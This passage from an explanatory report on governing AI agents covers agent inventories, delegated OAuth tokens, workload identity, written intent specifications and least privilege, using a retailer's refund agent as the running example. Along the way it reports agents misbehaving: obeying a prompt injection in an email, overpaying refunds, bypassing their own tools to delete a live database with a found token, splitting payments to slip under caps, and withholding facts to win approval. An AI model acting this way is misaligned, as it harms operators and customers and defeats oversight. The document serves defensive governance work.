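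| --- | --- | --- |
| 5% | 1,000 + 100 + 500 − 50 = 1,550 | Growth without limit |
| 15% | 1,000 + 100 + 500 − 150 = 1,450 | Levels off at 10,000, or ten per employee |

The monthly totals barely differ at first, so a firm could be above the threshold for some time without noticing. Even at 15%, the firm ends up with ten times as many tools as in the researchers' version without agents. A firm can also retire only the tools it knows about. A vendor study cited by Canale and Soulis suggests that security teams know of about a third of their firm's AI tools. Unless people abandoned some tools on their own, such a firm would have to retire 45% of the tools it knew about every month to reach 15% of the total.

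The model shows which quantities matter, but it is not a forecast. Nobody has measured σ, and Canale and Soulis don't claim that any firm is above the threshold. Limits on computing budgets and useful work would eventually stop growth. Looking for agents is worthwhile even without exponential growth, because one unknown agent with access to payments can cause a loss.

### What an inventory entry should contain

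Deciding whether an agent should still be running requires more information than its name. The entry below has the minimum. It covers all forty copies of the refund agent that the retailer runs in the busy season, because they share one task and one set of limits.

| Field | Entry for the refund agent |
| --- | --- |
| Owner | Finance manager, accountable for the agent; a named engineer, responsible for maintaining it |
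| Purpose | Refund customers for parcels that the courier has lost |
| Credentials | Service account in the order system; API key for the payment provider; tokens for the courier's site (names only, never the secrets) |
| Tools | Read customer messages, look up orders, read the tracking page, send refunds |
| Model | The exact version that the retailer tested on 2 November 2026; any change requires a new review |
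| Expiry date | 31 January 2027, after the busy season |

Naming the finance manager also makes clear who speaks for the retailer when its staff disagree about a refund. The engineer can fix the agent but shouldn't have to settle such disagreements. Microsoft makes the same distinction in Entra, its identity provider, where a technical "owner" administers an agent's identity and a "sponsor" is accountable for the agent's business purpose.

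Software can create part of a registry entry automatically, but a person still has to state what the agent is for. *AI Trust OS* (2026) describes a design that compares records from monitoring systems with the registry, adds any unknown AI system as "pending review" and flags it for an owner. This design can find only systems that already send such records. In a CrowdStrike demonstration that Columbus describes, the company's software found an engineer's agent and registered it with an identity provider without human involvement. An operator that admits every registered agent needs to keep automatic registration separate from approval, because otherwise the software would admit any unapproved agent it found.

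### When the owner leaves

An agent with its own service account keeps running after its owner leaves the company, and its credentials keep working. The remaining staff may not remember why it exists or notice when its task is no longer needed. An agent that uses an employee's login may instead stop as soon as the company closes that login, even if other staff depend on the agent.

Entra requires a sponsor for every agent identity, but Microsoft's pages give different impressions of what happens when a sponsor leaves. One guide says that sponsorship automatically passes to the sponsor's manager. Another page lists the same transfer as a task that an administrator selects when setting up a workflow for leavers. *Configure Lifecycle Workflows for Sponsor Mover/Leaver Scenarios* may explain the difference, because it warns that the transfer happens silently without such workflows. The manager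 could then be accountable for an agent without knowing it.

Semperis describes a worse outcome, in which deleting a sponsor's account leaves the agent with no sponsor. Entra's overview page then counts the agent as unmanaged. If the company only disables the account, the agent still appears to have a sponsor and the overview page does not show the problem. An operator should test the automatic transfer with a dummy employee before relying on it. The operator should also regularly compare the sponsors in its inventory with the list of current staff.

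Making a group the sponsor reduces dependence on one person, though each member may assume that another is paying attention. An expiry date protects against both problems, provided that the credentials expire with the inventory entry. Few firms seem to have a reliable alternative, as only 21% of respondents in the Cloud Security Alliance survey had a formal process for retiring agents. If the retailer's finance manager left in December and nobody took over, the refund agent would lose its access on 31 January. Some customers would then wait longer for their money, so the retailer should also warn the engineer a few weeks before the access expires.

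## Giving each agent its own identity

The retailer's staff can use the inventory to find out whom to ask about the refund agent, but the payment provider sees only the credential sent with each request, not the inventory. If a refund looks wrong, whether the retailer can trace it to the agent and stop only that agent depends on whose credential was used.

The retailer could let the agent log in as an employee or use a service account shared with other programs. It could instead give the agent its own identity, with permission to act on a named person's behalf.

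| Arrangement | Who appears in the logs | How to cut off the agent | Cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Borrowed user login | The employee, for everything the agent does | Close the employee's login, which stops the employee too | Almost nothing to set up |
| Shared service account | The account, but not which program used it | Replace the key, then update every other program that uses it | One account to maintain |
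| Own identity, acting for a named person | Both the agent and the person | Disable the agent or withdraw the person's permission | Registration, a server that issues tokens, and services that can check them |

The borrowed login is the quickest to set up. *Back to the Future*, a post from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), says it is already common for people to give agents their personal and company logins. But as Oswal and Cadeddu point out, every later log then attributes the agent's actions to the employee. If the refund agent used the finance manager's login and the manager denied sending the camera refunds, the payment log could not show which of them did. A coding agent on a laptop often creates the same problem without anyone sharing a password, because it runs commands under the developer's account.

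Giving each agent its own identity solves this but takes more work. Oswal and Cadeddu's system needs a helper program beside every workload (a running piece of software), so the retailer's forty copies could need forty helpers. The retailer must also decide what counts as one agent. The copies already share an inventory entry and can reasonably share an identity. Numbering them in the logs would be enough to show an investigator which copy misbehaved.

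### How a delegated token works

Most proposals for agents build on OAuth 2.0, the standard behind the screen that asks a person to let one app read their data in another. The app receives a token with limited rights instead of the person's password. An authorisation server, often part of the company's identity provider, issues the token, which can keep working while the person is away.

Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, in *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, extended this so that software can trade one token for another. They distinguish impersonation, in which the receiving service can't tell the agent from the person, from delegation, in which the agent keeps its own identity and the token contains both names. With delegation, a refund could work like this:

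1. The finance manager signs in and permits the refund agent to send refunds until 31 January 2027.
2. When the agent is ready to pay a refund, it sends the authorisation server a "subject token", which represents the manager, and an "actor token", which represents the agent. It also specifies the service it wants to use and the access it needs.
3. The server checks both tokens and whether this agent may act for this manager. It then signs a new token.
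4. The agent sends the new token to the payment provider with the refund request.
5. The provider checks the token and accepts or rejects the request.

The new token could contain the fields below. In real tokens, the expiry time is a number of seconds, and names are often web addresses.

```
{
  "iss":   "retailer-login-server",
  "sub":   "finance-manager",
  "aud":   "payment-provider",
  "scope": "refunds:create",
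  "exp":   "4 December 2026, 14:05",
  "jti":   "token-83121",
  "act":   { "sub": "refund-agent" }
}
```

From top to bottom, these are the issuer, the person whose authority the agent is using (the subject), the only service that should accept the token (the audience), the permitted access, the expiry time and a unique ID. In the standard, the last field, "act", identifies the acting party. Many tokens also include a "client_id", which identifies a registered piece of software. In *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation*, McGuinness (2026) proposes that tokens state the client, the person and the actor separately, so that services don't have to infer the actor from the registration.

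The actor token is optional in the exchange standard. Jones and colleagues say that if the agent sends only the manager's token, delegation is impossible and the result is impersonation. A company can therefore adopt the standard and still have logs no better than those from a borrowed login.

Anthropic's documentation lists the checks that an authorisation server makes on a related kind of token. The server confirms that it knows the issuer, fetches the issuer's public keys and verifies the signature. It then checks the token's type, audience, client, expiry time and ID. The payment provider would make similar checks and also compare the token's scope with the request. If somebody replaced "refund-agent" with another name, the signature would no longer match. A token meant for the courier's site would fail the audience check.

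The subject in this example is the finance manager because a customer has no authority to spend the retailer's money. The customer would be a better subject for a token used to look up an order, since the order system could then refuse to show the agent anybody else's orders. One conversation may therefore need tokens with different subjects. The refund token above doesn't identify the customer, so the retailer would need to record the order number alongside it.

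### When one agent calls another

Suppose the refund agent passes its refunds to a separate payments agent. It first obtains a token whose audience is the payments agent. The payments agent then sends this token to the authorisation server, along with its own actor token, and receives one that the payment provider will accept. The important fields are now:

```
"sub": "finance-manager",
"aud": "payment-provider",
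"act": {
  "sub": "payments-agent",
  "act": { "sub": "refund-agent" }
}
```

This is a delegation chain. The outermost actor is making the current request, and earlier actors are nested inside it. The provider can see the whole chain but must not base access decisions on the earlier actors, which Jones and colleagues make "informational only". If the retailer doesn't want the refund agent to start payments through the payments agent, the authorisation server has to refuse the exchange.

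A leading proposal for adapting OAuth to AI agents comes from South, Marro and colleagues (2025), in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*. They want a service to be able to verify that it is dealing with an AI agent, that the agent acts for a specific person, and that this person granted the necessary permissions. Their design uses three tokens:

- The user's ID token is the kind that ordinary logins already use.
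- The agent-ID token identifies the agent and can describe its capabilities and limits.
- The delegation token authorises the agent to act for the user. It refers to the other two tokens, for example by a cryptographic fingerprint of each, so nobody can substitute a different agent. It also includes an expiry time or a way to check for revocation.

Describing an agent's limits can matter as much as naming it. In one example, a doctor's agent logs in to a medical portal with basic credentials. The portal treats the agent as a doctor, although it can't process a video in the patient's file, and the doctor overlooks the standard caveat in the agent's diagnosis. With an agent-ID token describing this limit, the portal could have requested that a person review the video.

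In this design the user signs the delegation token, whereas in token exchange the authorisation server signs the new token. The finance manager's own signature would be better evidence in a dispute, since the provider would not have to trust the retailer's server. But every manager would then need to have and protect a signing key.

### Proving which software is running

All of this assumes that the refund agent can prove its identity to the authorisation server. If the proof is a secret in a file, anybody who copies the file can pass as the agent. With workload identity, the operator doesn't need to store a secret, because the platform that runs the software, such as a cloud service, confirms the agent's identity. The platform checks facts that the program can't set itself, including what it is, where it runs and under which account. If these match the registration, the platform issues a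 credential that expires within minutes, and renews it while the program runs.

SPIFFE, a widely used standard for workload identity, can also tie each credential to a temporary private key. The agent proves that it holds this key when it connects, so a stolen copy of the credential is useless without the key. Oswal and Cadeddu add that the receiving system must take the agent's identity from the connection rather than from the agent's message, where the agent could give any name.

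*AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026) applies workload identity to agents. Each agent gets exactly one identifier and, preferably, short-lived credentials. The paper calls permanent API keys an "antipattern" and says the language model must never have access to credentials, so that a prompt injection can't make it reveal them. The surrounding program can add the credential after the model has chosen a tool. The operator must also remove old keys from files the agent can read, which is where PocketOS's agent found its token.

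Workload identity is harder to arrange on a laptop, where agents often run under the user's account with keys in local files. It also doesn't help directly if the payment provider accepts only API keys. In that case the retailer could run a small service that accepts the agent's token and is the only program to hold the key. The provider's log would still show the same key for every request, so the retailer would need to keep its own record of each one.

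### Where the standards stand

By late 2026, a company could build most of this from established standards, but the standards bodies had not agreed on how to combine them for agents.

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes the OAuth standards, has gone furthest. Token exchange is already on its standards track. Kasselman and colleagues, who work at companies including Amazon Web Services, OpenAI and Okta, submitted their paper to the IETF as a draft that combines existing standards and defines no new protocol. At a June meeting, an area director supported the work but wanted the working group to finish earlier tasks before adding more (IETF, 2026). By September, the group had adopted the Kasselman draft and replaced it with its own version. Adoption means that the group will work on the text, not that it has approved it. Others have submitted competing or complementary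 drafts. For example, *AI Agent Authorization Integration Framework* (Liu and Xue, 2026) combines several OAuth extensions to cover user consent and chains of agents.

NIST is at an earlier stage. In February, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) set out ideas for a possible project. It drew over 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), a talk on the planned demonstration. In mid-November the project's page, NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, still invited comments ("SI" stands for "Super Intelligence", which the page mostly uses in place of "AI"). By then NIST had released a summary of the responses and opened a resource hub, but it had not yet drafted a project description.

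The OpenID Foundation publishes general-purpose standards that agent systems can build on. OpenID Connect adds login to OAuth, and South and colleagues base their tokens on OpenID Connect. AuthZEN gives services a common way to query a separate policy system about whether to allow a request. The Shared Signals Framework lets one system notify others of security events, such as the end of a login session. Kasselman and colleagues recommend it, among other standards, for agents.

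The Model Context Protocol has the most specific rules for tool servers. The July 2026 version of its *Authorization* (2026) requires a server to check that each token is meant for that server, and forbids it to accept or pass on any other. But authorisation is optional, and the rules don't apply to tool servers that communicate directly with a program on the same machine, so a product can support the protocol without checking any tokens. Tabata's *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28* (2026) describes the new version's six changes as clarifications of established OAuth practice. For example, a client must now check which authorisation server a response came from if the response includes that information.

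The Model Context Protocol's *Enterprise-Managed Authorization* (2026) describes an extension to the protocol that became stable in June. The extension lets a company use its identity provider to control which tool servers each employee can use. Employees no longer have to approve every server, and administrators get one record of access decisions. Okta was the only identity provider that supported the extension at launch, and the token format it relies on was still an IETF draft in May, according to the identity company WorkOS.

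### How identity fails

Long-lived keys remain the simplest way to lose control of an identity. Most are bearer credentials, so anyone who finds one can use it. NIST recommends short-lived tokens and a method called DPoP, in which the sender also proves possession of a private key. These measures work against thieves but are much less effective against an operator's own agent. The PocketOS deletion took a single request, so even a one-minute token, like one of the examples in the exchange standard, would have lasted long enough.

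Sharing an account can confuse the logs, and it can also defeat approval rules, as Wang and colleagues report happened with Kiro at Amazon. At the retailer, a rule requiring a second party to approve large refunds would offer little protection if the requesting and approving agents shared an account.

Delegation chains usually break at a handoff. If the refund agent's token were also valid at the payment provider, the payments agent could forward it, and the provider would record the wrong actor. The Model Context Protocol's rule against passing tokens on is meant to prevent this. If the payments agent instead used its own service account for the next call, the provider's log would omit both the finance manager and the refund agent. Even a correctly built chain can be lost when it reaches a system that represents actors differently. In *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth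 2.0 Token Exchange*, Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues (2026) point out that the exchange standard has no common rules for preserving or validating a chain over several exchanges. They propose six ways to do so, which differ partly in how much of the chain they disclose. For now, a retailer whose agents call another company's agents should test whether the name of every actor in the chain reaches the final system.

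Revoking a permission can also take longer than an operator expects. Suppose the retailer withdraws the refund agent's permission just after the payments agent has received a token that is valid for an hour. If the payments agent sends a $200 refund every ten seconds, it could send 360 more, worth $72,000, before the token expires. With a five-minute token, it could send only 30, worth $6,000.

Handoffs can extend this period. If an agent exchanges a five-minute token for another five-minute token seconds before the first expires, access lasts almost ten minutes. Jones and colleagues warn that an exchange doesn't closely link the two tokens, and that whether revoking the old one also revokes the new one depends on the system. An authorisation server can avoid the problem by checking the original permission at every exchange and never letting the new token outlast the old one.

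Kasselman and colleagues present short-lived credentials as an alternative to explicit revocation. This seems reasonable for an agent that reads documents, but five minutes is a long time for a credential to stay valid if the agent moves money. Oswal and Cadeddu instead check a kill switch each time an agent asks to act, so a stop applies from the next action. This adds some delay to every request, and the system refuses all actions whenever the checking service is down.

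### Who acted and whether anyone wanted it

Even if the retailer had set up agent identity correctly, the camera refund would still have gone through, because the agent would have sent a valid token with each of the three payments. Reyzelman (2026), in *Intent, Not Identity*, compares the identity layer now being built for agents to knowing who is at the door without knowing whether to open it. A prompt injection doesn't change an agent's identity, so the platform would keep issuing credentials to an agent that had just obeyed a line in a courier's email. Kasselman and colleagues accept this limit. They call an agent's task its "mission" and leave the question of how to translate a mission into permissions out of their draft.

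Operators who check actions also need to know who or what took them. A reviewer could notice three refunds for one parcel without knowing who sent them, but could not assign responsibility for them. If the agent, the accounting script and an employee shared a key, the retailer would not know which of them to stop or whose instructions to correct. Identity is often necessary to judge the action too, because a $150 refund may be proper for the refund agent and improper for an agent that only answers questions about deliveries. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, lists agent identity standards among the missing pieces on which other controls depend.

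A person's name in a token still doesn't prove that they were at fault. The finance manager permitted refunds in general and may never have seen the camera claim. An engineer may have written the word "each", and the model interpreted it.

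## Writing down intent so that it can be checked

Once the retailer knows that its refund agent sent the three camera refunds, it can call them a failure only by comparing them with what it intended. If nobody wrote those intentions down beforehand, the comparison depends on what its staff remember wanting. An operator can avoid relying on memory by settling an intent specification before the agent starts. This is a written statement of the agent's task, limits and forbidden actions, precise enough for somebody else to check.

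The retailer already has the agent's prompt in writing, but a prompt alone is a poor standard. It can be ambiguous, as the word "each" was. An engineer may reword it, and during a run the model reads it alongside customers' messages and web pages, any of which could contain a prompt injection. The prompt is also written for the agent being checked, so in practice its meaning depends on how that agent interprets it. A second model that judged the refunds against the same sentence might well interpret "each" the same way and approve all three.

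Clear wording doesn't guarantee obedience either. In *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*, Kamath, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested shop and airline agents given explicit policies in their instructions. One policy allowed refunds only to the original payment method or an existing gift card. When a simulated customer who had paid by credit card demanded a refund to PayPal and threatened to complain, Claude Sonnet 4.5 tried to issue it. Without outside enforcement, Sonnet 4.5 followed the policies 77.4% of the time and GPT-5 83.7%. Both models are more than a year old, and newer ones may do better.

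### From one sentence to a specification

The table expands the refund agent's one-sentence instruction and shows who or what could decide whether the agent had complied with each line.

| Part | What the retailer writes | What can decide it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Purpose | Compensate customers whose parcels the courier has lost | A person's or model's judgement |
| Permitted tools | Read messages, look up orders, read the tracking page, send refunds | A machine |
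| Amount limit | At most $200 in total for one parcel | A machine, if every refund carries a parcel number |
| Order of steps | Look up the order, confirm the loss, then send the refund | A machine |
| Evidence of loss | The courier lists the parcel as lost, not merely late | A machine if the courier uses fixed status codes, otherwise judgement |
| Forbidden data flows | No customer's details go to another customer | A machine for card numbers, judgement for a paraphrased address |
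| When to ask a person | The loss exceeds $200, or the customer's story conflicts with the tracking page | A machine for the amount, judgement for the conflict |
| Expiry | No refunds after 31 January 2027 | A machine |
| Parcels already replaced | Nothing | Nobody thought to write this |

A real specification would not contain the last row, because the retailer would learn of the gap only when something went wrong. The limit per parcel was also missing until the camera refund.

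*Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "structural policies" for the lines that a machine can check. Examples include requiring the user's approval before the agent uses a particular tool, and banning outside network calls after the agent has read a certain class of data, unless the data has been sanitised first. Checking such a policy against a record has three possible results: the agent complied, it violated the policy, or the question is undecidable because the record lacks a necessary field.

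Software can now translate plain English into machine-readable rules, but people still have to set the limits. AWS's *Writing policies in natural language* advises against a rule that permits transfers of a "reasonable" amount and recommends a figure such as $10,000. At the retailer, somebody has to decide how many days late a parcel must be before the agent may ask the courier about it. The finance manager and the head of customer service are likely to disagree, and it is much cheaper to settle the disagreement before the agent has paid anyone.

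### Rules about one action and rules about several

The simplest structural policies check each request on its own. A sample policy from AWS, which is almost the same as the retailer's rule, lets a user with the role "refund-agent" send a refund only if the amount is below $200. For the camera refund, this policy would have blocked the two payments of exactly $200, because "below" is stricter than "up to", and allowed the payment of $120. But blocking them would have been luck, because the agent could have tried again with $199, $199 and $122, all of which the policy allows.

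The sample is written in Cedar, an open-source policy language. As InfoQ (2026) explains, Cedar gives the same answer to the same request regardless of what happened before. This makes its decisions easy to audit, but no Cedar rule can describe a sequence of actions. The retailer's limit per parcel and its order of steps both concern sequences, so Cedar can't express either.

For sequences, researchers mostly use temporal logic, which *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, calls the dominant specification language in work on verifying agents. It adds operators about time to ordinary logic. G means "at every step", F means "now or at some later step" and U means "until". Take the rule that the agent must not refund a parcel before confirming that parcel's loss. For every parcel *p*, the rule is:

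(¬refund(p) U confirmed(p)) ∨ G ¬refund(p)

¬ means "not" and ∨ means "or". The left half forbids a refund for the parcel until the agent has confirmed the loss. But U also requires the confirmation to happen at some point, so an agent that correctly turned down an unproven claim would violate the left half. The right half allows for that case because it holds when the agent never sends a refund. Without the letter *p*, one confirmed loss would permit refunds for every later parcel.

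A machine can check this rule when the agent asks to send a refund. It's harder to check that every confirmed loss eventually leads to a refund, a rule that would expose an agent that closed complaints without paying. *AgentLTL* (Elkoussy and Perez, 2026) points out that an agent can't violate such a rule before the run ends, because it might still comply. Adding a deadline, say two days, gives the retailer a definite time to check.

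Elkoussy and Perez also show why checking the outcome alone isn't enough. In their example, two runs of an agent that answers questions about code give the same correct answer, but one run searched the files and the other relied on the model's memory. Similarly, the refund agent might never open the tracking page but still pay for a parcel that really was lost. Their system scores each run by the weighted share of rules it satisfied. This is useful for comparing versions of an agent, but an agent that broke one of ten equally weighted rules would score 90% whether it had skipped a greeting or overpaid by $320, so an operator should also look at the individual violations.

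Writing a rule formally can introduce new mistakes. Kamath and colleagues translated their refund policy into a condition that accepts the original payment method or any method whose name contains "gift_card". The English policy allowed a gift card only if it was already in the customer's account. Unless the refund tool checks who owns the card, the formal version would let a customer send the refund to someone else's gift card. Both Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 reached 100% conformance with their enforcement system, but such a system enforces rules as written, including any mistakes in them.

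Commercial products now support some sequence rules. AWS's *Temporal policies* describes Dogwood, an extension of Cedar that can require an approval within the past hour, count actions or keep a running total. The retailer could use a running total to stop the second camera refund. However, each rule covers only one session and at most the past 24 hours, and the calling software supplies the session's ID. If the retailer starts a new session for each conversation, a customer who writes three times could still receive three refunds for one parcel. The order system is a better place for this total because it keeps the order's history permanently.

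### AgentSpec

Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025), in *AgentSpec*, present a language in which each rule also includes a response. A rule has a trigger (the event that activates it), a check (the condition that must hold) and an enforcement, which can ask the user, make the model reconsider, run a preset action or stop the agent. In their example, a user asks an agent to send $100 to Bob. Bob is the user's son, but the agent might one day pay a new colleague with the same name, so a rule asks the user to confirm any transfer outside the family. The retailer's rule for expensive losses could look like this:

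```
rule @inspect_large_loss
trigger SendRefund
check parcel_value_exceeds(200)
enforce user_inspection
end
```

Someone still has to write the function that looks up the parcel's value. For the camera, it would return $520, so the rule would put even the first $200 refund on hold.

Wang, Poskitt and Sun tested both rules that they wrote by hand and rules that OpenAI's o1, a model from 2024, wrote for them.

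| Setting | Hand-written rules | Rules written by o1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Running code | Caught over 90% of risky programs | Caught 87.26% |
| Household robot tasks | Prevented every hazardous task | 95.56% of flagged tasks were hazardous; caught 70.96% of hazards |
| Driving | Full compliance with traffic rules | Prevented violations in 5 of 8 scenarios |

The researchers based the hand-written code rules on descriptions of the same risks they then tested. The results therefore show that AgentSpec can express rules for known risks, but not that an operator will think of the right rules. The rules also caught harmless behavior. In the code tests, 333 programs violated a rule, and the researchers let 58 of them through after inspection. In four of the 25 risk categories, they judged every program the rules caught to be harmless. In the robot tests, the agent's success rate on safe tasks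 fell from 58.62% to 54.26%, so the rules prevented about one in 13 of the safe tasks it would otherwise have completed.

### Signed statements of what a user authorised

A merchant who receives an order from a shopping agent needs proof that the customer wanted the purchase. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* uses signed "mandates" for this. Suppose the camera customer sends a shopping agent to find a replacement. If the customer is present, they sign a closed mandate, which covers one exact purchase. If not, they sign an open mandate in advance, with constraints such as the camera model, a maximum price of $550, and preferably a short expiry time. The agent later signs a closed mandate for a specific purchase, and the merchant's software checks it against the constraints. This check has to run in ordinary code, and the customer has to sign on a screen that no language model controls.

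The weak point is the drafting of the mandate, which the shopping agent does before the customer signs. AP2 leaves out of scope how the agent works out what the customer wants. If the customer wants a camera with a lens but the draft mentions only the camera, the customer may sign it in a hurry, and a purchase without the lens would then pass every check.

*When AI starts buying for you, trust becomes the product* (Fourez, 2026) announced Mastercard and Google's Verifiable Intent in March. Verifiable Intent links the cardholder's identity, the instructions and the resulting purchase in one tamper-resistant record. This should settle many disputes about whether a customer authorised a purchase, but not disputes about what the customer meant. The retailer could use the same technique for its own specification, with the finance manager signing each version so that nobody can change the limits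 unnoticed after an incident.

### The Verifiability-First proposal

Gupta (2025), in *Verifiability-First Agents*, proposes a complete system for comparing an agent's actions with a specification. It would work as follows:

1. The operator writes a specification in four layers: the objective, the forbidden or high-risk actions, ethical and business policies, and the thresholds that trigger extra checks.
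2. A wrapper around the agent's tools intercepts every call and creates a signed receipt. The receipt contains an ID, the tool's name, the time, and hashes of the call's arguments and result. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes if the data change.
3. The receipts go into a log that nobody can alter unnoticed.
4. Several "audit agents", which are simpler than the main agent, compare the log with the specification. They use fixed rules, a trained classifier and a comparison of the agent's explanations with its goals, and they combine the results into one score.
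5. If the score falls below a threshold, the system can demand an explanation from the agent, restrict its tools or pause it.

If the specification limits refunds to $200 per parcel, a fixed rule could flag the second camera refund, which brings the total to $400. If the specification only repeats "up to $200 each", the rule might pass all three refunds, and only the comparison with the agent's goals could catch them.

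But even the better rule needs the amount and the parcel number, and the receipts contain only hashes of these. A hash lets an auditor confirm a value they already have but doesn't reveal it. Gupta mentions that the audit agents also see the agent's outputs, but the formula for the score uses only the receipts. A working version for the retailer would need to give the audit agents the original arguments.

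Gupta built a version of the system and ran it for 150 test episodes, with small models of 7 to 13 billion parameters.

| System | Mean time to detect a violation | Mean time from detection to remedy | Episodes with a fully reconstructable sequence of actions | False positive rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No verifier | 35.4 s | 18.9 s | 62% | 15% |
| Simple log monitoring | 21.8 s | 11.3 s | 73% | 12% |
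| Verifiability-First | 11.9 s | 9.2 s | 85% | 9% |

These results are encouraging but hard to rely on. The paper's text gives a false positive rate under 7% and a remedy time of about six seconds, but its table has different figures. The text also puts the cut in detection time compared with log monitoring at 12.4%, but the cut calculated from the table is 45%. More importantly, Gupta doesn't report a miss rate, the share of violations that the system never caught. A system that quickly caught the obvious violations and missed all the others could have a low mean detection time.

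Other parts remain proposals. The paper introduces a benchmark called OPERA but gives no results under that name. It also defers privacy-preserving proofs, evidence sharing between organisations and adapting the challenge step to long tasks. Gupta also argues that an agent can't act undetected, since every valid tool call passes through the wrapper. This holds only if the agent can't get around the wrapper, and PocketOS's agent did bypass its own tools.

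### A refund that meets every rule

Suppose the courier loses a kettle worth $150. An employee sends the customer a replacement the same day, but the customer's complaint is still in the queue. The refund agent looks up the order, confirms the loss on the tracking page and pays $150. It has used only permitted tools in the right order, stayed below the limit and acted before the expiry date. The customer now has both a kettle and the money, although the purpose was to compensate for the loss once.

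The retailer can add a line about replacements, but the objection is that the specification will always miss some other case. The next customer may have received store credit, or the buyer and the recipient of a gift may both claim for the same parcel. Nobody can list every circumstance in advance, so following the specification never proves that an agent did what its operator intended.

The objection is correct, but some gaps are easier for an operator to close than others. Forrester's *Does Your ‘Agent Governance’ End Up Governing Everything But The Agent Itself?* gives five cases. In one, an agent splits a $5,000 payment into five transfers to get under a $1,000 cap. In another, an agent compiles 200 permitted look-ups into a customer database, and in a third, five agents each send the same customer their one permitted message of the day. An operator that has thought of these cases can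 catch them with totals and counts if the records cover every agent involved. Forrester regards such cases as unsolved, but also describes software that handles the split payment by accepting only one payment per invoice number.

Forrester's other two cases are harder to check because no total or count would reveal the problem. In one, an agent gets a manager to approve a supplier by leaving out a lawsuit and a failed quality audit. In the other, the user asks for the cheapest suitable hosting provider, and the agent recommends one that costs 40% more, because it is faster to set up. In both, a person or model has to compare what the agent reported with what it knew or was asked to do.

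One reply to the objection is default denial, where the system refuses everything that the specification doesn't permit. Cedar works this way, and a rule that forbids an action always overrides one that permits it. AgentSpec instead lets an action proceed if no rule applies to it. Default denial blocks many actions that nobody thought to forbid, such as the refund agent cancelling orders or changing addresses. It wouldn't have stopped the kettle refund, which was a permitted action in the wrong circumstances.

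Escalating unfamiliar cases might have worked. The kettle's order record contained a second shipment, a kind of entry the specification doesn't mention. A gate that held refunds for any order with unlisted kinds of entries would have sent this one to an employee, even though nobody had thought of replacements. But it would also hold many proper refunds, such as those for orders with a gift note, and it would have missed the problem if nobody had recorded the replacement.

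Operators can also revise the specification after each incident, and the tools for this are improving. AWS Greenlight, a service in preview, drafts rules from a company's documents and flags those that conflict, according to *AWS Greenlight uses math to stop AI agents from breaking company rules* (Pogorelec, 2026). Before accepting a change, staff can see which recorded calls it would have blocked. The retailer could use this to see how many past refunds a rule about replacements would have stopped. *Cedar as the policy language in OpenShell* (Raman, 2026) lists the ability to compare policies mechanically as one reason NVIDIA is adopting Cedar for its agent sandbox.

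Greenlight can also propose new rules based on an agent's recent activity. Staff should read these proposals sceptically, because if an agent has paid for late parcels for a month, such payments will look normal in its record.

Revision always comes after the first loss. That is acceptable when the retailer loses $150 learning about replacements, but not when PocketOS learns about its token from the deletion of its live database. So an operator should rely on revision only for actions that would do little damage or can be reversed, and require approval for the others from the start.

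### Agents whose prompts and code the operator cannot see

If the retailer rents its refund agent from a supplier, it may never see the prompt, the code or the model's reasoning. According to Forrester, such a customer receives a boundary on the agent's capabilities and a set of claims about its behaviour. The retailer's own specification then matters even more, because it is the only standard the retailer controls.

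Much of the specification still works, since most of its lines concern actions, not reasoning. AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026) describes rules that operate outside the agent's code, at a gateway between the agent and its tools. The retailer could use such a gateway to enforce its list of tools, its limits and the expiry date without the supplier's help. AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* recommends treating every language model as an untrusted actor, so the same rules should apply to an agent built in-house.

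The order of steps is harder to check. If the supplier's agent reads the tracking page through its own connection, the retailer sees a refund with no confirmation before it. The retailer can solve this by requiring the agent to use the retailer's own tracking tool. The lines that need judgement are the hardest to check, because a reviewer who can't see the agent's reasoning can only use its actions and messages.

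Some products ask the agent to submit its plan for approval before it acts. Forrester suggests that operators could assign a lower trust rating and tighter restrictions to agents that don't expose their plans, which would give suppliers a reason to cooperate. Other products take the planning away from the rented agent, which restores control but leaves the customer paying for what Forrester calls "a glorified function call".

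The retailer can test the supplier's claims before it signs a contract, but the supplier may later change the model or the prompt without telling anyone, so that the agent interprets the same specification differently. The contract should require notice of these changes. After a change, the retailer could lower the refund limit or have an employee approve each payment until it has repeated its tests.

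## Limiting what each agent can do

A lower refund limit protects the retailer even if nobody there knows how the supplier's model interprets its instructions, because the limit applies whatever the model decides. Permissions also reduce verification work. If the refund agent can't cancel orders, nobody needs to build a monitor for cancelled orders. Noyan (2026) similarly points out in *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* that an agent can't misuse a credential it doesn't have, however well it reasons or evades oversight.

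The credential has to be out of the agent's reach, though, unlike the one PocketOS's agent found in a file. Before the retailer stops checking for cancelled orders, it should confirm that the agent can't cancel one with any other key it can reach or any tool it is allowed to use.

Least privilege means giving an identity only the access its task needs, for only as long as it needs it. Many firms don't manage this. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) cites a vendor's analysis in which cloud identities used only 1% of their permissions. Help Net Security's *Machine identities outnumber humans 109 to 1* reports that more than half of respondents in the Palo Alto Networks survey said they could not consistently enforce least privilege for service accounts.

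### Roles, tasks and expiry

An operator can set an agent's access once, based on its role, or separately for each task. Noyan compared these approaches on 100 office tasks at an invented company with six departments. The 15 permissions were weighted by risk, with the riskiest counting three times as much as the safest. Limiting agents to their department's role removed 27.9% of the risk-weighted access that an agent with all 15 permissions would have. Adding a small language model that read each task and predicted the necessary permissions raised the reduction to 84.4%.

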